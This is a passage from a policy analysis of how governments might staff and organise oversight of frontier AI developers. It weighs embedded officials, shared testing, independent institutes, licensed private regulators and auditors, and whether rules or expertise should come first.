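Officials could also work inside the developers, and Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in frontier companies. These residents could see a test being set up, talk to staff over lunch and notice when a team stops using a safeguard, things a document would not show months later. But American meat inspectors were in the plants every day and still could not judge the plans, and the Montara emails show how easily a friendly relationship makes an official lax. Two residents at each of twelve developers would take 24 people,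 most of the AI Office's present safety team. Rotating them between companies would make them less likely to get too close to one, but each would then spend months learning how a new company works.

### Sharing tests, or leaving them to an institute

Countries could use fewer experts by testing each model once and sharing the results. Suppose three countries each spend 20 person-weeks testing a release and 10 judging the rest of the safety case. For 36 releases, they need 81 reviewers in total. If they share the tests but each country still judges the rest of the case itself, they need 45.

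International cooperation on AI safety has some political support. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has called for national AI safety organisations to work together more closely, and the EU has backed a proposal by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to Uuk. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. The American government opposes international regulation, which matters because many of the leading developers are American.

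Sharing tests also spreads their mistakes. If three regulators had relied on AISI's Zero Energy range, its misconfigured router would have affected the evidence in all three countries. A sensible compromise would be to share the expensive work of building tests but have a second country repeat a few of them with its own tools. Governments will still withhold some cyber and weapons tests for security reasons.

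Sharing testing between countries also raises a legal difficulty. A company appealing against an order can ask who ran the test, on which copy of the model and with what settings. If the people who ran it are in another country and cannot give evidence, the regulator may lose even though the test was sound. Countries would have to agree in advance to exchange full records and let their testers appear as witnesses.

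A government can also give testing to an institute that has no power to punish, as Britain has done, hoping that the institute will find it easier to recruit and that developers will be more open with it. This risks repeating what happened at Montara, where the officials who understood wells best did not review the applications. To avoid this, the law would have to let the regulator order tests from the institute, see the raw records and get the results by a deadline. The regulator would also need a few staff who could challenge the institute's results.

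Neither arrangement helps if testers cannot get access to the model. The AI Office had this problem with Anthropic's Mythos before the office's powers took effect. The Next Web reports that the Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access.

### Outside verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose giving private organisations a much larger role. The government would decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators whose methods seem able to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. The government would monitor the results and could withdraw a regulator's licence.

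Private regulators could match the salaries developers pay, and they would have a commercial reason to invent better and cheaper tests. But developers would choose among them, and a lenient regulator might attract more business. The market would also be small. If twelve developers were split among four private regulators, each regulator would have about three clients, and losing one would cost it about a third of its income.

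Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice when a private regulator does badly. Catastrophes are too rare to use as a measure, so the government would have to repeat some of the private regulators' work. Suppose private regulators pass 36 releases in a year, four of them on bad evidence. If officials recheck four releases at random and always recognise bad evidence, they have a 39% chance of catching at least one of the bad ones. Rechecking nine raises the chance to 70% and takes about seven full-time reviewers. That is far fewer than the 27 needed to review all 36, but the seven would have to be at least as good as the people whose work they check.

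Accrediting auditors is a more familiar arrangement. An accreditation body examines an auditor's qualifications and procedures, and companies hire from those it approves. This requires less of the government, but accreditation shows only that an auditor can do the job, which is weak evidence that the auditor did it properly for a particular client. In the American offshore scheme, the accreditation body was part of the industry's trade association.

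| Arrangement | Who selects the verifier? | Who pays? | Who checks the verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulators | The developer, from those the government has licensed | The developer | The government |
| Accredited auditors, as under SEMS | The company | The company | The accreditation body, and sometimes the regulator |
| Evaluators whom the AI Office appoints | The AI Office | The AI Office | The AI Office |
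| The reformed arrangement in Gujarat | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent engineers who repeat some measurements |

Of these arrangements, only Gujarat's has experimental evidence behind it. Governments could easily copy how it selects and pays auditors, using a levy to finance the fund. Checking the auditors' work would be harder, because testers can reproduce only some of the evidence, such as the results of a cyber trial.

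Anthropic has circulated a bill in the US Congress that would not require evaluators to have a licence. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. The company called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

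Governments may have reason not to license evaluators at first. Few organisations can test frontier models, officials may not know how to tell good evaluators from bad ones, and a slow licensing process could shut out small non-profits. But without licensing, a government could not revoke an evaluator's licence for poor work, so it would matter even more who chose and paid the evaluator. If the developer did both, the arrangement would resemble Gujarat's old system of environmental audits, in which industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors.

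The bill would make expertise even more important because the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Its experts would have to persuade a judge, probably within days and against the developer's own engineers. If the evidence were weak, the model would stay on sale, whereas a regime that required developers to win acceptance before release would refuse it.

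### Which comes first, the rules or the experts

A law could begin with prescriptive minimum duties, requiring developers to keep logs for two years, notify the regulator 30 days before a release, hand over a copy of the model and report any break-in within 72 hours. Ordinary officials can check all of these. Detailed rules can fall behind, as in British offshore regulation, where officials took eight years to write the first full set while the technology moved on. But duties to keep records and give access should age more slowly than rules about particular safeguards. They also preserve evidence that reviewers with more expertise will want later.

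Minimum duties do little to make a model safe, and companies may assume that meeting them is enough. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommended starting instead with high-level principles and making them more specific over time. They reasoned that nobody yet understood the risks well, that many safety practices were new, and that developers were best placed to improve them. Detailed rules written too early could make a poor method a legal requirement. Ritchie and colleagues, including Anderljung, later proposed a principles-based regulator of frontier AI for Britain.

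Schuett and colleagues attached two conditions to their principles: regulators should closely oversee how developers apply them, and governments should urgently build up their capacity. A government could easily adopt the principles and postpone both conditions, because principles take little work to write. The EU has come fairly close to this, since its duties took effect a year before its enforcement powers and it is still recruiting. Britain's offshore regulator, by contrast, did much of its hiring before the safety case rules took effect.

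The strictest approach is to forbid a release until the regulator has accepted the evidence for it, as Britain and Australia do with offshore installations. A shortage of experts then causes delay. If a full review takes 30 person-weeks, twelve reviewers working 40 weeks a year could complete 16, so if developers submitted 36 releases, 20 would still be waiting at the end of the first year. Companies would have a strong reason to support a bigger budget for the regulator, but an equally strong one to demand quicker reviews. To finish all 36 in a year, the reviewers would have to cut each review to about 13 person-weeks. A rule about release would also miss harm that models cause during testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

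Some people would rather a government waited until it had the experts. Weak review can be worse than none if customers, courts or ministers take a letter of acceptance seriously. In the earlier illustration, the weaker reviewers rejected few of the unsound safety cases, yet every company that passed had a letter it could show as evidence of safety.

If a government waits to regulate until it has a full team, developers will keep releasing models in the meantime, and regulators will miss the practice that teaches them much of their job. They need to read safety cases to become good at questioning them, and most companies will not write careful ones until a law requires them. The wait may also be very long, since finance ministries rarely pay for inspectors before they have anything to inspect.

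Governments can avoid much of this dilemma by requiring evidence before they are ready to endorse it. Developers would submit safety cases from the start, and the regulator would issue a dated receipt for each. The regulator could reject a case on any ground its staff were competent to judge, such as missing test results, and use an emergency power to stop a release if it found clear danger. It would issue letters of acceptance only after its reviewers had shown they could catch most of the flaws planted in test cases. Until then, some dangerous models would probably get through, as they would without any law, but no official would have called them safe. The law would have to stop companies from advertising the receipt as approval.
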